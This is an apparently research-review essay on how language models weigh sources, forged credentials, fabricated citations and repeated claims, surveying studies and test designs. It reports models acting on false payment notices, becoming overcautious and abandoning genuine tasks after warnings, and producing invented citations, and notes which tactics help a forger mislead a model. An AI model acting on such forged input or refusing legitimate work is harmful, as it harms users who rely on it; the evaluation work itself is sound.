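Suppose the balanced and suspicious models' thresholds were adjusted so that each accepted 95% of genuine items. Then z(H) would be 1.64 for both, and subtracting each model's d' would give its z(F). The balanced model would accept 37% of forgeries and the suspicious model 88%, whereas both accepted 16% at their original thresholds.

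Testers can adjust the threshold of a filter that scores each article. With a chatbot that only gives answers, they have to collect ratings or try several prompts, which may change more than the threshold. The right false-alarm rate also depends on how common forgeries are. If a news feed carries one forged report for every 1,000 real ones, a 5% false-alarm rate means blocking 50 real reports to catch at most one forgery. The real items in the test must also resemble the forgeries. Wang and Saxena point out that genuine breaking news also names its sources and sounds urgent, so a filter tested only on routine market commentary could look much better than it is.

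### Actions and stated trust

A model's stated view of a source may not match how it uses the source. Schuster and colleagues tested which sources models favored when resolving conflicting information, and also asked them directly which of two sources was more credible. The two preferences were opposite in 38 of 195 comparisons. Testers who care about consequences therefore need to record the model's actions.

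Kanaan and colleagues gave five models false notices about payments, schedules and similar matters, each paired with a genuine notice from the same fictional organisation. The user asked the model to act, and the model had simulated tools for making payments or changing a calendar. The researchers measured how often each model took the harmful action and how often it completed the genuine task. With a warning about misinformation, Gemini 3.6 Flash's rate of harmful actions fell from 29% to 7%, but its completion rate for genuine tasks also fell, from 89% to 48%.

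Suppose 100 of every 1,000 notices are false. The warning would prevent 22 harmful actions and leave 369 legitimate tasks undone, about 17 for each harm prevented. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious the harm is, since a stolen password may matter more than 17 missed calendar entries. If each action is counted as an acceptance, d' falls from about 1.8 to 1.4 and c rises from about −0.3 to 0.8, which means the warning made the model more cautious but no more selective about when it acted.

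The models also rated each notice's credibility from 1 to 7 before acting. With the warning, all five models' ratings separated false notices from genuine ones better than before, so better stated judgement need not carry over to actions. From the ratings given without a warning, Kanaan and colleagues calculate a belief–action gap:

gap = harmful actions on false notices rated 3 or lower / all false notices rated 3 or lower

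Gemini's figure was 27% and Qwen3 14B's was 99%. But Qwen also acted on 99% of all false notices, so its figure might just reflect a habit of doing what users ask. To show whether distrust makes a model less likely to act, a study should also report how often the model acts on notices it rated highly, and how many notices fall in each group.

Asking a model to rate a message before acting on it changes how the model acts. Without that step, the rate of harmful actions rose by an average of 15 percentage points, and Gemini's rose from 29% to 48%. Ordinary users seldom ask for such a rating, so a test that always includes it will tend to make models look safer than they are. Kanaan and colleagues also note that they do not distinguish payments made with a warning to the user from payments made without one.

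### Scoring choices that change the result

If an adviser recommends a forger's supplement but adds that the user should consult a doctor, Chen and colleagues count the attack as successful because the user still received the recommendation. *Correction or Manipulation?* counts only full adoption of the user's answer as a concession, so success rates from the two studies are not directly comparable. Researchers can check how much the scoring rule matters by scoring the answers both ways. In *Correction or Manipulation?*, counting qualified agreement as a concession changed d' by at most 0.09 and c by at most 0.12.

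The attack success rate can depend heavily on how the tester counts abstentions. Suppose that on 100 forged items an adviser adopts the false claim 20 times, rejects it 50 times and says 30 times that it cannot tell. The rate is 20% if the tester counts all items, 29% if the tester drops the abstentions, and 50% if the tester counts every answer that fails to reject the forgery. Refusals and requests for more information need their own codes. The models in *Correction or Manipulation?* asked a clarifying question in 16.9% of conversations, but the scripted user never answered, so the test couldn't show whether a good question would have exposed a bad source.

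Some tests don't allow abstention. Schuster and colleagues first made models choose between two conflicting claims, then repeated the test with "Can't be answered" as a third option. With sources shown, Qwen2.5 32B gave that option an average probability of 46%, and OLMo-2 7B gave it 0.2%. Adding the option didn't change the ranking of source types for 11 of the 13 models. Forced choice may be adequate for showing which sources a model prefers, but it would exaggerate how often a model like Qwen acts on that preference.

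Most studies have thousands of answers to score, so they use a language model as the judge. For *Correction or Manipulation?*, three people independently coded 100 replies that the judge model had classified. They agreed closely on whether the tested model had conceded, with a kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Kappa was 0.78 across six finer categories, but only 0.47 on whether a model had credited the user with changing its mind. High agreement among people shows that a category is clear, but researchers still need to check that the judge model applies it the same way.

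Models are poor judges of their own answers. Chen and colleagues asked them to rate the credibility of their answers to consumer technology questions, without telling them that some search results contained planted pages. After successful attacks, the models rated their own answers 0.61 out of 1 on average, while a separate judge rated them 0.30. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, was also one of the models under test, so Claude Opus 4.7 rejudged a sample of GPT-5.4-mini's cases and agreed with the original judge every time. It is also useful to run the judge on clean cases, which exposed one false positive in this study.

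Results also depend on how test items are selected and presented. *Correction or Manipulation?* keeps only questions that a model answers the same way several times, which removed 14–33% of usable questions depending on the model. This reduces random changes but also removes the questions on which a false source might have had the most influence. Wang and Saxena found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored false news every time when the prompt marked it as adversarial. When the same items led the news feed as ordinary headlines, the model changed its decision in 46% of trials. The items' position changed along with their label, so the difference cannot be attributed to the label alone.

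Repeating a test many times on a few items can make the results look more certain than they are. Two of Wang and Saxena's false reports each changed the agent's order for all 15 stocks in all 10 repetitions. If the 150 trials of each report were independent, the lower end of a 95% interval would be 98%. But repetitions on the same stock tend to agree, so the researchers treated only the 15 stocks as independent, which gives a lower end of 78%.

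Studies with more complicated statistics can handle this with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a random sample from the data, with replacement, and recalculates the result. *Correction or Manipulation?* draws questions, keeping all the conversations about each one together, because drawing individual conversations would treat ten arguments about one question as ten separate questions.

### A minimum test design

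A test of forged credentials should vary independently whether the claim is true and whether the credential is genuine. The citation experiment in *Correction or Manipulation?* does not do this, because the user cites a real textbook only when right and an invented one only when wrong. A model could therefore do well by recognising either the book or the correct answer.

The smallest design that separates the two has six conditions. Here they are with invented acceptance rates:

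| Claim | Genuine credential | Forged credential | No credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| False | 40% | 35% | 10% |

Each topic should appear in all six conditions, in separate conversations and with the wording otherwise unchanged. With 100 topics, that means 600 conversations per model, plus neutral controls and repetitions. When the adviser has to compare sources, the tester should present them in both orders. The tester should record how far the answer moved in each conversation, using a probability, a numerical estimate or a graded scale, and should code actions, hedges, questions, abstentions and refusals separately. The statistical analysis should be done by resampling topics. The adviser also needs some way to tell a genuine credential from a forged one, because otherwise it should treat both alike.

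In the invented results, the forged credential raises acceptance of false claims by 25 points, from 10% to 35%. The genuine one raises it by 30 points, so the adviser also defers too much to real experts who are wrong. A tester who ran only true claims with genuine credentials and false claims with forged ones would compare acceptance rates of 90% and 35% and calculate a d' of 1.67. Comparing genuine with forged credentials on the same kind of claim gives a d' of 0.44 for true claims and 0.13 for false ones, so most of the apparent skill at spotting forgeries was knowledge of which claims were true.

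## Experiments that change only the name of the source

A test with six conditions takes a lot of resources, so many researchers use the simpler design that Hovland and Weiss tried on students. In this design, the wording of a claim stays the same and only the source named beside it changes. If the model's answers change, the name caused the difference.

Experiments that change only the source's name measure how much the name affects a model's answer, which may differ from how much it should. Newspapers usually check facts, so a reader with no other information has a reason to prefer a newspaper's version to a stranger's. Because the model has no way to check the name, these experiments can't measure how well it tells real attributions from forged ones, but they can show which names would be most useful to a forger.

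### Invented sources and conflicting facts

Schuster and colleagues designed their experiment so that models could not rely on what they already knew. They took 373 fictional people, buildings, products and other entities and wrote alternative values for attributes such as a birth date or a headquarters, discarding implausible ones such as a married child. This gave them 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts. They presented each pair as two plain tables, to remove any effect of writing style, and showed the tables in both orders. The sources were also fictional: newspapers and government agencies in invented towns, people with common American names, and social media users such as @GrantedMortal7505. They tested 13 open models with between 3 and 72 billion parameters.

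The outcome was the shift in answer probability described in the previous section. Every model's preferences were consistent. If a model favoured one type of source over a second, and the second over a third, it also favoured the first over the third. The combined ranking put government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. The models' rankings agreed fairly well, with a score of 0.74, where 1 means identical.

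All 13 models also preferred a fact with any source, even a random username, to one marked "No source available". For one small model, Gemma 3 4B, a government agency's name shifted the answer by about 30 percentage points when the rival fact had no source, but by only 3 points when the rival fact came from a social media user. With a model like this, a forger gains much more by adding any name at all than by choosing a prestigious one. Part of that gain may come from the "No source available" label, which the model could interpret as a warning.

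Within each type of source, the models favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers. Personal details mattered much less. Most models leaned slightly towards people with academic titles, older people and women, and towards newspapers from the same place as the person or building in question. The preference for women is the reverse of what some studies of human readers have found.

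*A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025) seems to conflict with this result, because it found that demographic details affected models' expressed trust more strongly than they affected people's. But expressed trust is a different measure from the effect of a name on an answer. When Schuster and colleagues asked their models directly which of two sources was more credible, the models usually stated the same preference they had shown in their answers, but more strongly (139 of 195 comparisons). They also agreed with each other more. In the 38 comparisons where the stated preference was the opposite of the actual one, the model's actual preference had often been an outlier. For example, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B were the only models that favoured facts from younger people, yet when asked, they rated older people as more credible. A survey of what models say about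 sources would therefore make their preferences look stronger and more alike than they are when the models answer questions.

With no sources shown, nothing in the prompt favoured either fact, so "Can't be answered" was the right choice. But nine of the 13 models gave it an average probability of 20% or less, and seven of those gave it less than 3%. Adding sources made little difference to most of them, except Llama 3.1 70B and the three larger Qwen models, which gave it 40–56% once sources were shown. The models had to answer without reasoning first, so models that reason before answering might abstain more often.

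### A weak source that repeats itself

Schuster and colleagues then gave the less trusted side an advantage in numbers. One government agency stated one fact, and social media users stated the other in one of three ways:

| Social media side | Average shift caused by the addition |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with their own copy of the table | 33.9 points |
| Two users, named together above a single table | 6.2 points |
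| One user, whose table appears twice | 30.0 points |

The first and third versions made every model favour the social media claim, but with the second, the models still preferred the government agency.

The models responded about five times as strongly when one user posted the same table twice as when a second user agreed with the first. A careful reader would give more weight to the second user, whose agreement is some evidence provided that neither user copied the other, because a repeated post adds nothing. The models' response resembles the illusory truth effect in psychology, in which a statement seems truer to people who have already heard it.

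This makes corroboration easy to fake, because the forger doesn't need to invent a second source. Repetition worked even when the repeated table had no source. Telling models to weigh the credibility of sources and ignore simple repetition weakened the effect, but in most cases did not restore the original ranking. Training, covered in a later section, reduced it further. A search system could remove exact duplicates before they reach the model, but reworded copies of a claim would be harder to catch.

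### Friends, experts and other models

In the preceding tests, the models could not answer from their own knowledge. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) instead used questions that models can usually answer alone, and added a line reporting how a group of friends, experts or other language models had answered. The groups had one, three, five or nine members, so a line might report that nine domain experts had all said no. The study tested Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1. Each model answered 300 yes-or-no questions from each of BoolQ (reading comprehension), StrategyQA (reasoning in several steps) and ETHICS (moral judgement).

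The reported answer was right half the time, whoever had supposedly given it. These are the shares of questions that the models got wrong, first alone and then after a group of nine had unanimously given the wrong answer:

| Questions | Alone (range across models) | After nine other models | After nine experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 10–12% | 16.0% | 36.5% |
| StrategyQA | 4–11% | 15.5% | 39.0% |
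| ETHICS | 13–38% | 38.7% | 63.9% |

Attributing an answer to nine friends had about the same effect as attributing it to nine models. Attributing it to experts misled the tested models far more often, even on BoolQ, where the prompt includes a passage that contains the correct answer.

Whether this is too much deference depends on how reliable it was reasonable to assume the experts were, since the models weren't told that these experts were right only half the time. For Llama on BoolQ, Bajaj and Tiganj also measured answer probabilities. When nine experts agreed on the wrong answer, its odds typically rose about 2,900-fold, compared with 40-fold for nine models and 10-fold for nine friends. By Bayes' rule, a 2,900-fold rise is justified if the nine experts are independent and each is right 71% of the time. The matching figures are 60% for nine models and 56% for nine friends. None of these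 is an unreasonable estimate of a single source's accuracy. The assumption of independence is more doubtful, because experts who trained on the same textbooks tend to make the same mistakes, and a user who invents one expert can just as easily invent nine.

In a second experiment, one human and one language model gave opposite answers. When the human was an expert, the tested models changed their answers in only 7–13% of trials, but 81–95% of those changes were towards the expert, depending on the collection. Each question appeared once with the human right and once with the human wrong, so the human contradicted the tested model's original answer exactly half the time. These figures imply that a lone expert who contradicted that answer overturned it in about 13% of cases on BoolQ and StrategyQA and 21% on ETHICS. A language model that contradicted it, with the expert on the other side, overturned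 it in only 1–5% of cases.

These rates combine cases where the expert was right with cases where the expert was wrong. Llama's answer probabilities on BoolQ separate the two. A wrong expert still raised the odds of the wrong answer about 20-fold, while a wrong friend had almost no effect. When the friend was right and the other model was wrong, Llama moved towards the other model's answer.

Labelling a source "human" does not always make models trust it more. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024) found that models more often cited documents labelled as written by humans, even when a model had written them. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms. But when asked to choose which should make a prediction,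 the models favoured the algorithm, even if the experts had the better record. Smaller models were more prone to this mismatch.

### The user against the database

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!*, tested how six older models, including ChatGPT-3.5 and Llama 2, respond when documents retrieved from a database contradict the user. They took a passage that answers a question, changed the answer in a second copy and had a model reword that copy. They put one copy in the user's message and the other in the database results, then swapped them. The models were up to three times as likely to give a wrong answer when the false copy came from the user as when it came from the database.

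Li and colleagues call this authority bias, although the user never claims any expertise. They attribute it to undue trust in the user as a human. But the model may simply have been following instructions, because the user's message asked it to read the user's own passage and answer from it. The order of the two passages made no significant difference, so passage order doesn't explain the result, but instruction-following still could.

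A follow-up test showed that the models had difficulty judging which passage to trust. Given only the true passage, they answered correctly 88–94% of the time. When asked to pick the more trustworthy of the two passages, with the sources named, they were right only 49–59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The two passages were equally fluent and differed in one fact, so the models could use little besides the source label and their own knowledge to choose between them.

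### Real outlets, journals and shops

Experiments with invented sources isolate the effect of source type, but a forger is more likely to borrow a real organisation's name. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models pairs of items with identical content attributed to different real sources. The models had to pick the news story with higher journalistic standards, the better research paper or the more reliable seller. Most had clear favourites, particularly among news outlets, and the models with strong preferences largely agreed on which sources were best. The smallest models had weak preferences. Larger models may therefore be more easily misled by a borrowed name, because they have learned more about the organisation's reputation.

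Some of the models' reliance on learned reputation was sensible. They chose a paper attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for medical topics and 19% for computer vision. They chose Best Buy, an electronics retailer, 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries. The task's wording also gave them a reason to consider the name, since an outlet's name is relevant to its journalistic standards.

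Other preferences are harder to defend. Khan and colleagues replaced the names with credentials such as follower counts and founding dates, which are as easy to forge as a name. Models treated a source's founding year differently from the equivalent age in years. GPT-4.1 Mini appeared to favour sources with fewer followers when asked directly, but gave more weight to high counts when choosing between articles. Only the h5-index, a measure of how often researchers cite a journal's recent papers, had a consistent effect across models and types of question.

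The form of a source's name also affected models' preferences. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons under its full name, but in only 53% under its real X handle, @apfactcheck. Models were better at connecting a handle with its owner when the handle resembled the owner's name. Khan and colleagues warn that impersonators could exploit this, since a fake account's handle can resemble an organisation's name more closely than the real one does.

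Khan and colleagues tested whether names still matter when the content differs, using 3,855 news events from AllSides, a website that collects articles on the same event from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Models chose one of three articles, with the outlets' names hidden, shown or swapped. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and their choices shifted with the names when these were swapped. Models chose an article from a right-leaning outlet much more often when it carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist one. Telling the models not to favour any outlet did little to reduce the preference and sometimes strengthened it.

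Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, found similar preferences in newer models that search the web for themselves. Their 12 models looked for products, hotels and research papers. To isolate the name, Song and colleagues took pairs of items that met the same requirements, one from a website the model tended to favour and one from a website it tended to avoid, and swapped the two websites' names. They then calculated how much more often an item was chosen under the favoured name:

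| Model | Products | Hotels | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 27.0 points | 20.1 points | 14.1 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 26.5 points | 11.8 points | 9.7 points |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 43.7 points | 8.6 points | 15.0 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 points | 14.9 points | 21.4 points |

A gap of 64.7 points means the model chose the item about 82% of the time under one name and 18% under the other.

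Using a trusted name to break a tie between equally good items does the user no harm. But Song and colleagues also compared pairs of items in ordinary search results where one item met an extra requirement, counting only cases where the model chose exactly one of the two. When the worse item came from a favoured website and the better one from an avoided website, the median model chose the worse item 68% of the time. The figure was 2% in the reverse case and 19% when both websites were neutral. The items differed in more than their source names, so the names may not explain the whole gap.

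Models sometimes used the website to guess facts that the listing left out, such as by assuming that a favoured shop usually has low prices. When Song and colleagues added the same acceptable price to both listings, Tulu 3 8B's choice of the favoured shop fell from 88% to 59%. Qwen3.5 27B's fell only from 96% to 94%, so the missing price explains little of its preference.

Such preferences can arise from training that never mentions reputation. Song and colleagues trained three small models to choose the better of two products, using pairs of made-up shops. One shop in each pair had the better product 80% of the time. Afterwards, the models chose that shop's product in 70–75% of cases where both products were equally good. The models showed no preference when the better products were split evenly between the shops. They had learned something true about the shop, but kept relying on it even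 when the product descriptions showed that neither product was better. A forger who uses a good shop's name benefits from this preference even with no record of selling good products.

### Clinical notes, forum posts and a senior clinician

A 2026 study by Omar, Klang and colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health* tested whether language models could spot false medical statements in three kinds of text: real hospital discharge notes to which doctors had added one false recommendation, health myths from Reddit, and short clinical scenarios written for the study. The study covered 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts, according to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, but *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a statement from the researchers' institution, Mount Sinai, gives nine models and over a million prompts.

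*Medical False Statements* (Dennstädt) reports that, with neutral prompts, the models accepted 46.1% of the false statements in discharge notes and 8.9% of those in Reddit posts. The claims differed as well as the sources, so the gap may not reflect the hospital's authority. One note recommended cold milk for bleeding caused by an inflamed oesophagus, while one of the Reddit myths involved inserting garlic into the rectum. Models may recognise well-known myths more easily than a subtle error a doctor has just invented. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to put the same false statement in both a note and a post.

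Another part of the study came closer to changing only the source. The researchers presented the same statements again with various rhetorical framings, including an endorsement by a senior clinician with over 20 years of experience. Science-Based Medicine reports that the endorsement raised acceptance from 32% to 35%. The effect appeared in the discharge notes and the written scenarios, but not in the Reddit posts. A claim that many people agreed with the statement reduced acceptance to about one in eight.

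Differences in how the questions were worded may have affected these numbers. In the examples that Science-Based Medicine quotes, the neutral prompt asks whether the text contains anything medically incorrect, while the clinician prompt asks whether the statement is correct. The models also had to report whether each prompt contained a logical fallacy, which may have made them suspicious of an obvious appeal to popularity. The 3-point rise is therefore an uncertain estimate of how much a clinician's name adds. It is also an average over 20 models, so the effect could be much larger in some of them.

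The choice of model affected acceptance of false statements far more than the clinician's endorsement did. GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false statements overall, while Gemma 3 4B accepted more than 60%. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters averaged above 45%, and those with more than 30 billion were typically below 25%. However, gpt-oss-20B did better than many larger models, and specialised medical training often made models worse. MediPhi, a medical model, accepted 0%, but only because it refused to answer almost everything.

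### Competence, motive and trust in a speaker

A title such as "senior clinician" suggests competence, but not the person's motive for speaking. Research on people treats competence and motive separately. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites evidence that people find scientific research less credible when they learn it was privately funded. It also cites work suggesting that people weigh advice much as an ideal Bayesian reasoner would, by working out what the adviser knows and wants. *Beyond Skepticism* (2026) defines vigilance similarly, as the link between how far a listener should change their mind and the speaker's trustworthiness and incentives.

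*What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) argues for distinguishing between a source's identity, its past reliability, and the quality and independence of its evidence. A label like "newspaper" combines several of these. Guo and colleagues' test, described earlier, avoids this problem by stating each source's accuracy outright.

A speaker's motive matters most when some speakers are known to be lying. In the party game Werewolf, a hidden team of wolves tries to deceive the villagers, who must identify the wolves. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, had language models play 200 games and collected 1,224 messages in which one player accused another or voiced suspicion. They then showed 40 configurations of open models (1 to 120 billion parameters) what a villager would see in those games. Each model rated the accuser and the accused from −3 (surely a villager)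 to +3 (surely a wolf), read the message, and reported how far each rating should move.

In this study, a model's trust in a speaker came from what had happened in the game rather than from assigned labels, and the accusations themselves varied. When a model trusted the accuser, its suspicion of the accused rose by an average of 0.94 if the accuser was a villager and 0.96 if the accuser was a wolf. Yang and colleagues conclude that models accept accusations from trusted players without considering that those players may be deceptive. But a model that trusts two players equally should respond equally to equally convincing accusations, even if one player is secretly a wolf, so its mistake was to trust the wolf in the first place.

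Accusations from players the models already distrusted provide a clearer test. Wolves know who their teammates are and usually gain by accusing villagers, so an accusation from a likely wolf should, if anything, make the accused look more innocent. On average, the models still became slightly more suspicious of the accused. Only models with at least 30 billion parameters became less suspicious, by 0.12 points, and only when the distrusted accuser really was a wolf.

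The smallest models, with up to 4 billion parameters, also changed their ratings of the accuser. When a player they already suspected accused someone else, they rated that player as less likely to be a wolf, by 0.56 points for real wolves and 0.97 for villagers. The largest models rated both as more likely to be wolves. Each model saw its earlier rating before reporting a change, so anchoring may partly explain the size of these shifts. Even so, a wolf could appear more trustworthy to the smallest models by accusing another player.

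## Experiments with invented citations and impossible statistics

A forger can support a claim with a citation to a study that doesn't exist, or with statistics that no study could have produced, rather than with a borrowed name.

The organisers of ACL (2026), a conference on computational linguistics, found more than 100 accepted papers that cited non-existent literature. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) measured how often 12 open models produced invented references when answering 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine. The fabrication rate was 4.8% for models with only their initial training on text and 56.7% for versions that developers had trained further to answer users. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply only in the second group.

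### FalseCite and its judge

*Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis* (Mao, Kaushik and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to citations for false claims. Its dataset, FalseCite, contains 82,000 false claims, some from a collection of statements about Wikipedia topics and the rest made from wrong answers to science exam questions. Each claim appeared both on its own and after an opening such as "According to" or "Researchers from", followed by one of 29 organisations. In one version the organisation was random, and in another it was the one whose subject best matched the claim. Most of these openings name an institution without citing a particular study.

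These are the shares of replies that a judge model labelled as hallucinations:

| Model | No citation | Random organisation | Matching organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 62% | 78% | 71% |
| Mistral-7B | 35% | 53% | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24% | 64% | 61% |

GPT-4o-mini made the fewest errors without citations, but citations raised its error rate the most, by about 40 points. This increase doesn't show how many more false claims it accepted, because a reply could be labelled a hallucination even if it corrected the claim. In one test, the prompt said that World Health Organization data called water falling from the sky "erosion". GPT-4o-mini replied that there seemed to be a misunderstanding and that the correct word was precipitation or rain. Mao and colleagues list this reply as a hallucination because it accepted the invented attribution. Yet they count as correct a Falcon-7B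 reply that credited the same organisation with saying Led Zeppelin was a rock band.

The judge, GPT-4.1, had no internet access and scored 75.2% on a separate test of spotting hallucinations. How plausible a citation looked also affected its verdicts. When Mistral-7B repeated a false claim, supposedly from *The Wall Street Journal*, that the Golden State Warriors play only in California, the judge accepted it. It rejected claims with absurd citations more readily, which could explain why random organisations appear to do more harm than matching ones.

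FalseCite also contains only false claims, so it can't show whether a citation makes models reject true ones.

### True claims with fabricated citations

Khurana and colleagues added true claims in AuthorityBench. They took 110,282 claims from general knowledge, science, medicine and law, about half of them true. Each claim appeared once with a real citation and once with a fabricated one, for a total of 220,564 prompts, and again with no citation as a baseline. The citations gave an author, a venue and a year but no title, and the researchers worked them into 40 different sentence patterns. Another model, Qwen3-8B, judged whether each reply contained a hallucination. The table gives the resulting error rates:

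| Model | True claim, no citation | True claim, fabricated citation | Reported rise, in points | False claim, no citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8% | 43.8% | 22.3 | 39.9% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 17.6% | 37.3% | 19.6 | 21.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.1% | 47.1% | 15.0 | 17.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12.5% | 22.7% | 10.2 | 11.2% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 35.9% | 40.6% | 3.8 | 21.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20.0% | 24.1% | 3.7 | 42.2% |
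| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.0% | 16.3% | 3.2 | 19.4% |

More capable models were not reliably better at resisting fabricated citations, since Gemma 4 31B's rate rose more than the much smaller Gemma 3 4B's.

For Llama, Phi-4 Mini and Gemma 3 4B, the reported rise doesn't equal the difference between the first two columns. Khurana and colleagues ran these three models on all the prompts and the other four on a subset of 15,000. They probably subtracted a full-set baseline from a rate measured on the subset. The discrepancy is less than one point for each model, too small to affect the main result.

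A more serious problem is the incorrect statement that true claims with fabricated citations had the highest error rate in every model. Gemma 3 4B made errors on 24% of these claims but on 42% of uncited false claims. DeepSeek's rates were 16% and 19%, respectively. In the other five models, the error rate was higher for true claims with fabricated citations than for uncited claims, whether true or false.

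When a claim was false, adding a fabricated citation lowered the error rates of Llama (by 13.9 points), Claude (by 6.5 points) and GPT 5.4 mini. It raised the error rates of Phi-4 Mini and both Gemma models by up to 4.6 points and made no clear difference to DeepSeek's. Someone trying to spread a false claim through Llama, Claude or GPT 5.4 mini would therefore have done better without the invented citation.

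If Claude's errors were rejections of true claims and acceptances of false ones, adding a fabricated citation cut its acceptance of true claims from 68% to 53% and of false claims from 17% to about 10%. In signal detection terms, its discernment, d', barely changed, from 1.42 to 1.33, but its bias against accepting claims, c, rose from about 0.2 to 0.6. On this reading, the citation acted more like a warning than an authority, making Claude warier of true and false claims alike.

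### What counted as an error

The accuracy of that calculation depends on its assumption about what counted as an error. A model shown a true claim with an invented citation could respond in at least three ways. It could deny the claim, which would be a mistake. It could confirm the claim but say that it can't find the source, which would be the best answer. Or it could confirm the claim and repeat the citation as if it were real. AuthorityBench uses a single yes-or-no label for all of these, so its results can't distinguish doubt about a citation from denial of a claim.

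The judge received the correct answer and details of the source, but Khurana and colleagues do not print its instructions. If it was told to count any endorsement of a fabricated source as a hallucination, that would have raised the error rate in the condition the study highlights. Two researchers also labelled 1,500 replies, agreeing on 90.7% of them (kappa 0.83). As described, these figures measure the researchers' agreement with each other and are little evidence of whether the judge agreed with them.

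With fabricated citations, the error rate on true general-knowledge claims was 78% for Llama, 77% for Claude and 69% for GPT 5.4 mini. These claims are short statements that can be checked on Wikipedia, so it is hard to believe that Claude denied three-quarters of them. It seems more likely that many replies questioned the citation or repeated it. General-knowledge claims make up about a fifth of the dataset, but at a 77% error rate they would account for about a third of Claude's errors on true claims with fabricated citations.

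The real citations are a poor comparison for the fabricated ones. The general-knowledge claims had no academic sources, so Khurana and colleagues borrowed author names, venues and years from the citations for science, medicine and law. Even in science and medicine, the citations came from different datasets than the claims, so the cited work would rarely have supported the claims. This may be why real citations also raised the error rate on true claims in six of the seven models, by up to 15.6 points.

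The legal citations are an exception, because the researchers extracted the real ones from the same court documents as the claims. Legal claims were also the least affected by citations. DeepSeek's error rate on them was 7% with legal citations and 36% with citations from other fields. Khurana and colleagues suggest that the distinctive format of legal citations makes models more careful. Alternatively, the models may have objected to medical or scientific sources cited in support of legal rulings, and the judge may have counted these reasonable objections as errors.

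A better version of the test would score the claim and the citation separately. It would also need real citations that support the claims they accompany, and titles that a model with a search tool could look up.

### When a journal's prestige matters

AuthorityBench groups venues into four levels of prestige, but a venue's level had little effect on error rates. Depending on the model, error rates for fabricated citations varied by 0.5 to 3.7 points across the levels, and they never rose or fell steadily with prestige. The region suggested by an author's surname had no consistent effect either. The citation's format mattered more. Citations at the start of a sentence were among the two most disruptive formats for five of the seven models, and a bare author and year was the least disruptive for six.

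Prestige matters more when models have to choose between sources. In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend one of ten computer science papers. The researchers then swapped the authors, venues and citation counts of high-ranking and low-ranking papers, leaving the titles and abstracts unchanged. The models changed 39% of their recommendations, mostly in favour of papers that now had better credentials, even though two of the three prompt versions told them to judge only the content. In a pilot study with three small models, the venue's prestige had the strongest influence and the authors' institutions had almost none.

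The two results are compatible. A model judging a single claim can often rely on what it already knows, and has no other source to compare. But when a model chooses among ten papers on the same topic, several may be suitable, so a famous conference can decide which one it picks. A forger may therefore still gain from naming a leading journal when the adviser is ranking sources, despite the lack of a prestige effect in AuthorityBench.

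### Impossible numbers in a work conversation

Checking a citation takes a library database, but Pradhan and Goley put the evidence of forgery in the text itself. In each trial, an AI assistant reads a workplace chat in which four sources disagree about a number, and a colleague asks for its best estimate. In one scenario, an investment firm wants to know what share of a software company's customers stay. The sources are a senior partner, a bank, a corporate customer and the firm's own analyst. The analyst's message comes in six versions:

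- a figure from "my churn model", with no further detail;
- the same figure with a sensible description of the data and method;
- that description with a valid confidence interval;
- that description with an impossibly narrow interval;
- technical jargon that doesn't suit the task, with a statistic;
- the same jargon without the statistic.

The valid and impossible versions describe the same method in the same words, so the description can't explain a difference in the model's estimate. The researchers also varied how many of the other sources agreed with the analyst. They ran more than a million trials across three scenarios and six main models, plus variants for further checks.

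The other scenarios concern the return on an advertising campaign and the prevalence of a disease, and their flaws are harder to find. The advertising analyst reports an experiment in 14 regions with a p-value of 0.00003. There are 3,432 ways to divide 14 regions into two groups of seven, so a test that compares the actual division with every alternative can't produce a p-value below 1 in 3,432, or about 0.0003. But the analyst never mentions using this kind of test, so a reader would have to assume it.

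In the disease scenario, the analyst reports a correlation of 0.97. Pradhan and Goley estimate that measurement error limits the correlation to about 0.75. They also cite published correlations of around 0.87, so that limit can't be strict, and 0.97 is implausible rather than impossible. Only the customer-retention example contains a contradiction that a reader can find with simple arithmetic.

### How much the impossible numbers helped

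The main outcome is the source weight defined earlier, measured when the analyst disagreed with everyone else. A sensible method with valid statistics raised the analyst's weight by 0.45 on average compared with a bare claim. Much of that increase may be justified, since an analyst who explains where a figure came from deserves more trust than one who doesn't. The unsuitable jargon had little effect on the estimates.

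Impossible statistics are fairly judged against the same message with no statistics. On average, they added about 74% as much weight as valid statistics. For example, if the analyst received a weight of 0.40 with the method alone and 0.50 with valid statistics, impossible statistics would raise the weight from 0.40 to about 0.47. Impossible statistics should have added no weight, and arguably should have reduced trust in the analyst.

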